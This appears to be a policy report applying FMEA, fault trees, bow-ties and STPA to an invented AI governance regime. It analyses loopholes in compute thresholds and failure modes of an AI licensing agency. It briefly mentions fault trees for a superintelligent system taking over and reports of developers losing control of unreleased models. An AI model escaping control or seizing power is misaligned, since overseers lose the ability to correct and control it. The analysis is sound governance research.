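# Engineering Hazard Analysis Applied to AI Governance: Failure Modes, Fault Trees, Bow-Ties and Systems-Theoretic Methods

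## Hazard analysis and the AI rules it is applied to

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. An engineer takes a design, such as a chemical plant or a missile launcher, asks in a fixed order what could go wrong with it, and records the answers so that somebody can change the design. Four of the methods in use start from different places. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail. A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to its causes. A bow-tie diagram places that event between the safeguards meant to prevent it and those meant to limit the damage. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies when the actions of whoever or whatever controls the system would be dangerous.

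Like engineered systems, the laws, agencies and treaties that make up AI governance have parts with specific functions, such as a duty to file or an office that reads the filings. These parts depend on one another, and some exist only to catch what the others miss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, already count government regulation, insurance and the courts among the controls that keep a system safe, alongside interlocks and spare parts. FMEA has also been used outside manufacturing. *Health preparedness plan for dengue detection*, written ahead of the Tokyo Olympics, applies the method to a country's arrangements for recognising and responding to an imported disease.

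The better reason is that a regime can fail even when every part works as its designers intended, and such failures are hard to find by checking the parts. The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands is an engineering example. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Gas formed, and an automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as it was designed to do, which also trapped the gas. Pressure then rose faster than the relief valves could release it. Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the safety equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst.

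Her account also covers the Dutch regulators, who lacked resources and left companies to find their own shortcomings. At annual inspections, they confirmed that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot checks. The claim that the inspectors also "worked as designed" is more arguable, because they let pass some conduct that they might have called violations. An AI agency could do better, reading every filing carefully and on time, and a disaster could still happen if the dangerous model came from a training run slightly too small to require a filing.

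### The rules, and an invented example

Rules for advanced AI use a fairly small set of instruments. Many begin with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model to its data. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. The similar term FLOP/s measures speed. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets one at 10^26. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, so developers run many chips in parallel; 20,000 such chips would finish in 58 days.

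Above the line, a government may require a developer to report what it is doing, obtain a licence, or admit inspectors. Governments can also make promises to each other about training runs or chips, but then they must find a way to check on each other without a common authority over them.

The following regime puts these instruments together. It is invented, and serves only as an illustration.

- (a) A compute-threshold law: developers must notify an agency of any training run above 10^26 operations.
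- (b) A licensing agency: it reviews the developer's safety evidence before a model's release, and may inspect the developer and suspend or revoke its licence.
- (c) A two-state treaty: both states cap training runs, register AI chips (the specialised processors used for training) and admit inspectors to declared sites. They also rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers to learn of anything undeclared.

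The example is simpler than any real regime would be. It has no appeals procedure or budget, and the treaty's cap has no numerical value.

### Losses, hazards and failures

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The stakeholders have to name their losses before the analysis starts, which is much easier for an aircraft maker than for the parties to a treaty. In the example regime, both states would presumably list mass casualties caused with the help of an AI model. A developer would want to add the theft of its trade secrets by an inspector, and a state might add the exposure of its military sites.

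A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The handbook illustrates this with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how many people live nearby, which the plant's engineers cannot fully control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. For the example regime, a hazard might be that a model able to help kill thousands of people is publicly available while nobody with the power to withdraw it knows what it can do.

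By this definition, a hazard is a state of the whole system, so "the agency mislaid the notification" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants the system to be in. The handbook points out that "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because preventing it would mean not building aircraft. Similarly, "a very capable model exists" is not a hazard for an agency that licenses such models, although it could be one for a treaty that caps them. Analysts who don't settle this first may later argue about safeguards when they actually disagree about what the regime is for.

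Much writing on AI risk uses "hazard" differently from Leveson and Thomas. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as the source of a risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in calling it a source of potential harm. Under these definitions, a model's skill at designing pathogens can itself be a hazard. Leveson and Thomas's sense suits a regulatory regime better, because a regulator usually has more power over the circumstances in which a capability exists than over the capability itself.

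A failure is narrower than either and means that some part does not do its job. A safeguard is anything that stops a failure or other cause from leading to a loss, or that limits the loss. Designers commonly install several safeguards so that one will hold if another fails, but this works only to the extent that different things defeat them. When several fail together because of something they share, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, site of the 1984 gas disaster, had many layers of protection. Leveson describes how poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them so much that some, including the refrigeration, were switched off.

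The example regime has a weakness of this kind. Notification under (a) depends on what a developer chooses to report, and inspection under (c) depends on what a state chooses to declare. If the developer and the state collude to hide a data centre, that single decision defeats both safeguards. The treaty includes intelligence services and whistleblowers because they do not rely on what developers report or states declare.

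### Two models of how accidents happen

Behind each of the four methods lies a view of what an accident is, and there are two such views.

In the older view, an accident is the end of a chain of events, most of them failures. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a metal tank. Moisture gets in and causes corrosion, which weakens the metal until the tank ruptures at its operating pressure and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break the chain with a lining to keep out moisture, thicker walls, or a screen to catch fragments. FMEA starts with the parts and traces such chains forward. A fault tree starts with the accident and traces its causes backward, joining several chains with AND and OR. A bow-tie traces chains in both directions and shows where the safeguards are.

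According to Leveson and Thomas, this kind of reasoning requires that the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, that there are no feedback loops, and that interactions can be studied a pair at a time. Putting probabilities on the events also requires assuming that they are random in the statistical sense. Corrosion roughly fits that assumption, but a developer who reads the law and plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under its threshold is making a deliberate choice.

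STPA is based on a newer view, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its internal representation of the process. The handbook's simple example is air traffic control. Airlines acting independently might all send their aircraft to Chicago at five in the afternoon, so a controller above them enforces a minimum separation. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce the limits that safety requires. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be an inaccurate process model, late feedback or an instruction that was wrong from the start.

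In Leveson and Thomas's account, the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though none of its parts broke. Software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the spacecraft's legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew about but which was missing from the software's requirements. The software treated this signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. An analyst checking the components one by one would have found no fault in the sensors, the legs or the software. An agency could make a similar mistake if it took an absence of notifications as evidence that nobody is training large models.

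Leveson and Thomas treat the chain of failures as a special case of STAMP, which would make the older methods subsets of the newer one. But both are advocates of STAMP, which Leveson devised, and practitioners of the older methods claim a wider scope for them. Ericson (1999), a specialist in fault trees, lists software, humans and procedures among the things a tree can cover, and an analyst could write "threshold set too high" in one of the boxes. The methods probably differ in what they prompt people to look for. Someone who goes down a list of parts asking how each could fail has no particular reason to ask whether the threshold was a good idea. Which method finds more is therefore partly an empirical question, and Leveson concedes that there are very few scientific comparisons between STPA and one established rival, the hazard and operability study used in the process industries.

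### Where the methods came from

All four methods were developed around hardware, much of it military. FMEA originated in the American armed forces in the 1940s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 but notes that published accounts disagree about the year and the organisation; some say Ford invented it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two earlier military standards and gave all the department's branches a common procedure.

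Fault trees were first used to analyze how the Minuteman nuclear missile might launch without an order. Boeing, which applied the technique to the missile, dates it to 1962 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Ericson credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs with developing it and starts his history in 1961. The bow-tie's origins are less certain. The usual account is that it came from teaching material at the chemical company ICI in the late 1970s and that Shell made it standard practice in the early 1990s.

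STAMP is the youngest of these methods, and its inventor considered organisations early on. Leveson (2004) argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that methods built on failure events can only partly account for human decisions and organisational risk.

### How they reached AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) is the fullest early attempt to apply these methods to advanced AI. It reviews risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental tasks. Koessler and Schuett collected more than 100 techniques, starting with an international standard that catalogues them and adding others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They cite earlier uses of FMEA on AI risks, fault trees for a scenario in which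 a superintelligent system takes over, and a bow-tie for the release of a harmful one.

Koessler and Schuett recommend the bow-tie because it is simple and focuses on safeguards. They only "encourage" STPA, the lowest of their three grades, because it takes a long time to learn and apply. They say a company should start with bow-ties and add STPA for complicated problems. They left out FMEA and fault trees because these techniques come from hardware reliability and may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes. However, they note that the left half of a bow-tie is a fault tree, so fault trees are not excluded entirely.

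Not all of their reasons carry over from a company to a regime. They assumed that hardware failures matter little to catastrophic AI risk, but said they would reconsider the hardware techniques if, for instance, developers came to rely on control mechanisms built into chips. They also dropped techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because AI companies seemed to have no routine task that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. But a licensing agency's work consists largely of routine tasks, and the example treaty depends on an accurate count of physical chips. A step-by-step method like FMEA therefore has more uses in a regulator than in an AI company. The concern about interacting causes still applies, and is if anything greater when states and companies react to each other.

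Two of their cautions about the bow-tie also matter for governance. Drawing the diagram may only set out what people already know, and the finished diagram needs protecting because it would show a malicious reader where the safeguards are weak. A legislature has to publish its threshold, so it cannot keep it confidential the way a company can with its diagrams.

Most later work has kept to models and the companies that make them. Touzet and colleagues adapt all four methods to advanced AI but expressly leave the design of institutions to policymakers. They sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance, so the regulator uses hazard analysis but is not itself analysed. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the field in February 2026, found that the use of safety engineering and hazard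 analysis in frontier AI was still comparatively limited. Their review deals mainly with organisations that develop, deploy and integrate AI systems. Analyses that treat the regulator as part of the system, as Leveson did at Moerdijk, are rarer for AI, and much of the experience with them comes from other institutions, such as NASA and the agencies that oversee drugs and drinking water.

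## Failure mode and effects analysis of a compute threshold

An FMEA starts with a list of functions, the jobs that the parts of a system have to do. For each function, the analyst lists the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes, and records each one's likely causes, its effects and any existing means of detecting it. The analyst then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time. A detection score of 10 means that nobody would notice the failure. The three scores are multiplied to give the risk priority number, which the team uses to decide where to start. The last column of the table lists remedies, and the team scores the row again after a remedy is carried out.

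The early steps of the analysis are almost routine for a pump. It should deliver a set amount of water per minute, so it can fail by delivering none, too little or too much, or by delivering it late. A statute has no such components. It works better to treat each job the rule has to get done as a component, and to note who has to do it, than to go through the statute clause by clause. A clause can be clear and still not achieve what the legislature wanted.

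Law (a) of the example regime works only if the developer counts the operations in a training run and somebody decides which operations to count together. The threshold of 10^26 operations also has to separate models that deserve the agency's attention from those that don't, and the law has to reach whoever does the training. The agency's handling of notifications is a separate process with its own failure modes.

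*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends the method to teams that build AI systems, partly because it is easy to use. It also cautions that the analysis is limited by the expertise of the people doing it. The same limit applies to analyzing a law, since a lawyer might notice that "training run" is ambiguous but not know that one model can be trained on another model's outputs.

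### The thresholds in force

The European and Californian thresholds both bind developers at the end of 2026. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

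The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. National Law Review lists the model reports among the obligations already in effect. A 2023 US executive order set a third threshold, also at 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

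### The worksheet

The example law is simpler than either of these, but most of its failure modes are theirs as well.

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the operations | Developer's total comes out too low | No standard way to count | A model just over the line goes unreported | Cloud provider's records, if the agency asks | Prescribe one method |
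| Decide which operations belong together | Developer trains in stages, each below the line | The law refers to single runs; fine-tuning comes later | A model well over the line in total goes unreported | Almost none | Add up all stages for each model |
| Pick out dangerous models | A small model learns from a large one | The large model's compute does not count | Advanced capability below the line | The large model's owner may notice | Extend duties to models with a large "teacher" |
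| Pick out dangerous models | A model gains capability from more compute in use | Only training counts | The total understates what the model can do | Capability tests, which are optional below the line | Count unusually heavy use |
| Pick out dangerous models | The number goes out of date | Algorithms improve | More and more capable models fall below the line | Public test results | Review the number regularly |
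| Reach the developer | Training happens in a third country | The law stops at the border | Nobody in the regime reviews the model | Intelligence; records of chip sales | Attach duties to sale as well as training |
| Leave other models alone | The line catches harmless models | Compute is a rough proxy for danger | Agency and developers spend effort for nothing | Developers complain | Add a second test |

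The main defence of compute thresholds applies to the whole table. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that compute is a crude proxy for a model's danger. But it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of what a model can do require the model to exist. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter, to select which models the regulator examines. Evaluations would then determine what the developers of those models must do.

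Using the compute threshold as a first filter answers the complaint about catching harmless models fairly well, because a later evaluation can exempt them. It does less about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since nobody evaluates them. Much of the dispute about thresholds is over how often the filter misses such models.

### Counting and dividing

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but think the details matter little. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error amounts to six months' growth. An error of that size is tolerable for the regime as a whole, but it still matters to a developer whose estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

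Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers usually train a model in at least two stages. A long pre-training stage gives it general abilities, and fine-tuning then adjusts it with smaller, more specialised data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern that stage, fine-tuning typically adds about 1% to the total, and other companies fine-tune models so often that nobody could keep the count current. But they also report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute.

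As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the figure from published data on how a model's prediction error falls with more training. The error varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs, so an improvement must be around 2% to be distinguishable from chance, and that takes 14.4% more compute. A developer who uses less than this is probably adapting the model, while one who uses more may be continuing its training and calling it fine-tuning.

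Newer evidence favours counting all training compute, including compute used after pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward after pre-training, has become relatively more important, and it uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong. The 1% figure from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to current models. SB 53 already counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

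The example law does not add up compute across training runs, so a developer could train a model in three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations each, reaching 1.2 × 10^26, without having to notify the agency. Copying California's wording would fix this, but it would not fully deal with model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a finished model with untrained parameters and trains the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. At 76%, a model that would normally take 10^26 operations takes 2.4 × 10^25, which would not trigger a notification even if every stage were counted.

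### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, as Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the student may need as little as a tenth of the compute used to train a similarly capable model from scratch. Orca, for example, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. However, a tenfold saving is near the high end. In another comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The models in these examples are also small by current standards.

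A developer can use its own large model as the teacher and never release it. Under the example law, this helps the developer little, because the duty to notify arises when the teacher is trained. In California, the reports are due only when a model goes to outside users, but the largest developers must also summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

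Distilling somebody else's model is the bigger problem. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns "the core" of the companies' development strategy. Toner's testimony cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that three of the companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

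The agencies were concerned with stolen capabilities, and their accusation is not evidence that anyone distils models to stay below a threshold. The effect on a threshold is the same whatever the motive, because the student's compute total excludes the compute the American company used to train the teacher. How long the advantage lasts is disputed. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, thinks the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

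Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Legislators could apply the same duties to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Both depend on the regulator knowing that distillation took place, and a company that did it without permission is unlikely to say so. As the detection column shows, the teacher's owner is better placed to notice, because it can see when thousands of accounts ask systematic questions. The example law might do more by requiring the owner to report such patterns than by requiring the student's developer to disclose the distillation.

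### Capability gained at inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A developer can use more compute per request, for instance by letting the model reason longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These ratios vary by task.

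Ansari finds that the European threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary arrangements all leave out inference. Ansari also summarises a 2024 argument by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, that the relation between training compute and risk is not stable enough to regulate by. Ansari concludes, more mildly, that thresholds are useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens after training.

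The best defence here is that every request becomes more expensive, so Pistillo and Villalobos expect that developers may find this route uneconomic. That holds for a product with millions of users, but cost is much less of an obstacle to somebody who needs one very good answer, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in a bank's software, and such uses are the regime's main concern. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and adding it to the total, which would require the agency to monitor how people use models as well as how developers make them.

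### An ageing number

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of ability as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and the example law would no longer cover it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this problem the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

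California's threshold already misses models that some officials worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell outside it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to lower the threshold. They add that there can also be reasons to raise it, because experience may show that models of a certain size are fairly safe, and because cheaper computing brings ever smaller organisations over the threshold.

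In Europe the pressure is mostly to raise the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 developers expected to take tens more past it within months. The Commission can change the number without new legislation and had listed a review among its priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to an update. California's procedure is even slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to revise the definitions, and the legislature then has to act.

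### Training abroad, and harmless models

Training in a third country takes a developer outside both the example law and the treaty. Real legislators limit this problem by regulating where models are offered as well as where they are developed. A company that wants European customers has to deal with the Commission wherever its computers are. This approach gives regulators no leverage over a developer that doesn't want those customers, and little over one that puts its model online for anyone to download. Heim and Koessler's point about outside verification suggests also having cloud companies confirm how much compute a customer used, which they can do without revealing the customer's trade secrets. This fails if the cloud company is also out of reach, or if a state hides the chips, which is a matter for the treaty's inspectors.

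The harmless models matter mainly because they use up the agency's time. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is probably enough for 20 models, but tens more would stretch the team, and some of those would not need evaluation. California reduces the burden with its revenue test. A Michigan bill drops compute altogether and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easier to audit than computing operations, but cheaper training would make a spending threshold obsolete in much the same way.

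### The risk priority number

The scores below are invented, like the regime itself, and another team would choose others. Training abroad gets a severity score of 10 because nobody in the regime would see the model. It gets an occurrence score of 2 because a company would have to move its chips and staff out of both states. A miscounted run gets a severity score of 4 because a model slightly over the threshold is probably not much more dangerous than one slightly under it.

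| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product | Rank by product | Rank by severity, then occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted run | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5= | 6 |
| Training in stages | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation | 8 | 7 | 8 | 448 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability at inference | 7 | 8 | 6 | 336 | 2 | 4 |
| Outdated number | 8 | 9 | 4 | 288 | 3 | 2 |
| Training abroad | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 5= | 1 |
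| Harmless models caught | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 | 7 | 7 |

Training a model abroad and miscounting a run's compute both have a risk priority number of 100, but the first could lead to mass casualties from a model that no authority had examined, while the second would probably result in a late form. A team that ranked problems by this number would treat the two as equally urgent and address them only after four others.

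The tie is a symptom of a more basic fault, which is that FMEA multiplies ordinal scores. The scores put numbers on qualitative judgements, a practice Touzet and colleagues call semi-quantitative estimation, and they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplication treats it as if it were.

The same judgements about severity can produce opposite priorities, depending on which numbers the team happens to pick for the scale. Suppose the team had given the miscounted run a 5. It would still sit between harmless models at 3 and training in stages at 7, so the order of severity would be unchanged, but its product would be 125 and it would outrank training abroad, at 100. If the team had instead given harmless models a 2 and the miscounted run a 3, the order of severity would again be unchanged, but the miscounted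 run's product would be 75 and training abroad would rank higher.

Small disagreements over scores also have large effects. If one analyst thinks the owners of large models are good at spotting distillation and scores detection at 5 instead of 8, the product falls from 448 to 280 and distillation drops from first place to third. The thousand possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products, so very different problems often tie. Experiments on the method can test whether teams agree on the scores in practice.

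The simplest alternative ranks the rows by severity, then by occurrence within each severity level, as in the last column. This uses only the order of the scores, so renumbering them without changing that order cannot change the result. The Defense Department's 1980 procedure similarly sorted failures into four severity categories, then considered their likelihood. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, places risks on a grid of impact against likelihood. Since 2019, the joint handbook of the American and German car industries has replaced the product of the scores with a table that assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority, giving severity the most weight.

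Severity-first ranking is hard to apply to AI because almost any gap in the law could lead to catastrophe if it let the wrong model through. A team that scores the worst imaginable effect will give nearly every row a 10, so it has to score the effect it expects. A high rank also doesn't determine what to do. Training abroad ranks first in the last column, but the drafters of law (a) can do little about it on their own, and they might sensibly fix the wording about training in stages right away.

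Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are real quantities, such as failures per year and deaths per failure, but nobody has such numbers for most of these rows.

### Combinations, and harm without failure

An FMEA worksheet treats each failure mode separately and doesn't prompt the analyst to combine them, but some of these failures are worse together. If distillation cuts training compute by a factor of ten and heavy inference replaces another factor of a hundred, a model trained with 10^23 operations could in principle match one trained with 10^26. Nobody has shown that the two reductions multiply in full, because the estimates come from separate experiments. But Pistillo and Villalobos note that hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 by the end of 2024, so even a partial effect would greatly change which models the agency has to worry about.

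Remedies also interact. Raising the threshold is the obvious way to avoid catching harmless models, but it worsens the problems of distillation, inference and ageing. Lowering it does the reverse. The worksheet lists these problems in separate rows with separate remedies, although the drafters have to trade them off when setting a single number.

Harm can also occur without any failure, and whether an FMEA finds it depends on how the analyst defined the functions. In the three rows on distillation, inference and the outdated number, the developer counts operations correctly, stays below the threshold and obeys the law. Those rows are in the table only because the analyst defined the function as "pick out dangerous models". They would not be there if the analyst had written "notify the agency of every run above 10^26 operations", which is closer to what the law says.

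FMEA can miss hazards even when the analyst chooses the function well. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, describes how models that are each below the level of catastrophic risk might exceed it together, for example when an attacker combines models that evaluators have separately found safe. This could happen even if every developer notified the agency and the agency assessed each model correctly. CSIRO's guide lists missing this kind of system-level problem among the method's drawbacks, because the analyst works up from individual failures and in this case there are none.

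## How an AI licensing system can fail, step by step

A licensing agency has few parts that can break, but its procedure can fail. Process FMEA, a variant that manufacturers use for assembly lines, applies the same kind of worksheet to each step of a procedure. Somebody might skip a step, do it badly, do it late or rely on the wrong information.

The worksheet below follows a licence from agency (b) of the example regime. The regime has no rule on renewal, so suppose a licence lasts a year. The worksheet leaves out the scores. It adds a sign that would let an outsider notice each failure, because agencies rarely announce their own failures.

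| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Revealing sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Developer uses the model internally for months before applying | The duty begins at release | A dangerous model is at work without review | Long gap between the training notice and the application |
| Evidence | Applicant submits only favourable tests | Applicant chooses and runs them | Agency judges a biased sample | Tests that somebody started but never reported |
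| Evidence | Evaluator softens its findings | Developer picks and pays it | Weaknesses go unreported | Evaluators that never fail anyone |
| Review | Staff cannot judge the evidence | Too few skilled people | Agency repeats the developer's summary | Unfilled posts; no tests of its own |
| Review | Review runs late | More applications than staff | Useful products wait; pressure for shortcuts | Growing queue |
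| Decision | Model goes out by default | A deadline passes | Nobody has reviewed it | Approvals without written findings |
| Decision | A politician overrules the staff | The agency's head serves at a minister's pleasure | Wrong approvals or wrong refusals | Decisions that depart from staff advice |
| Decision | Agency refuses a safe model | Officials get blamed for disasters, seldom for delay | People lose the benefits | Harmless use of the same model abroad |
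| Conditions | Waivers become routine | Each one looks reasonable | The condition lapses in practice | Rising number of waivers per licence |
| Inspection | Inspectors adopt the developer's view (capture) | Shared careers; reliance on its information | Violations go unpunished | Fewer findings while incidents continue |
| Renewal | Agency renews on old evidence | The model changes constantly | The licence describes a different model | Test dates older than the current version |
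| Suspension | Agency acts too late | High burden of proof; many users | Harm continues | Long gap between first report and order |

Most of these signs are ordinary administrative statistics, so a legislature could require the agency to publish its queue, vacancies and waivers without settling any technical questions about AI.

A list of steps covers little of what people do outside the procedure. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for computer simulations of policy, provides a useful vocabulary for these responses. It covers 1,233 laws and other policy instruments, and sorts the responses of 34 kinds of actor into 15 actions. The worksheet already includes "comply", "disclose" and "audit", but not "litigate" or "lobby". A developer might sue to delay a suspension or lobby for a higher threshold. The benchmark also lists 12 mechanisms by which a policy takes effect.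 One is substitution; for example, customers refused a licensed model may turn to an unlicensed one. These lists are only prompts for finding possible failures. The benchmark scores predictions of who is affected and whether they gain or lose, but not the mechanisms.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three American proposals, none of which is law, show how far legislators have dealt with these failures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act includes a full licence, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and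 hold models to government safety standards. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft about two weeks later.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July version had sponsors from both parties and would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting rules for frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee on 23 July and is still pending there. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version keeps stronger state laws in place, but it has no binding federal safety standards, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

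The July version would license the organisations that check developers. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one of these verifiers, and could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary ordered it not to. The steps in the worksheet would therefore apply to the verifier's licence, and there would be no licence application to decide for the model itself.

### Use before any licence applies

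A licence tied to release leaves a serious gap because it does not cover a model that its developer uses only in-house, perhaps to write code or do research. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asks for examination before internal as well as external deployment. Drug regulation closed a similar gap long ago by requiring American companies to file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they test a new drug on people, years before they apply to sell it.

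The SAFE AI draft goes furthest here, requiring tests before internal deployment. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research. MONITOR would require approval at release. FRONTIER's July version falls between the two. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the Secretary could suspend such use, but someone would have to recognise the danger first.

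In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposes regulating the firm, which would cover every model it builds, released or not. Ball points out that developers already update models almost weekly. An annual renewal could hardly keep up with that, but a review of how the firm tests its updates might.

### Evidence and the people who produce it

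An applicant can mislead the example agency without lying, by running ten tests and submitting only the best four. Selective reporting also occurs in drug research. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared 74 trials registered with the FDA with what appeared in journals. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials had favourable results, but the FDA's own analysis put the figure at 51%. The FDA could see the failures because companies had to register their trials. The example agency could similarly require developers to register an evaluation before running it, although quick automated tests are much easier to run unrecorded than clinical trials.

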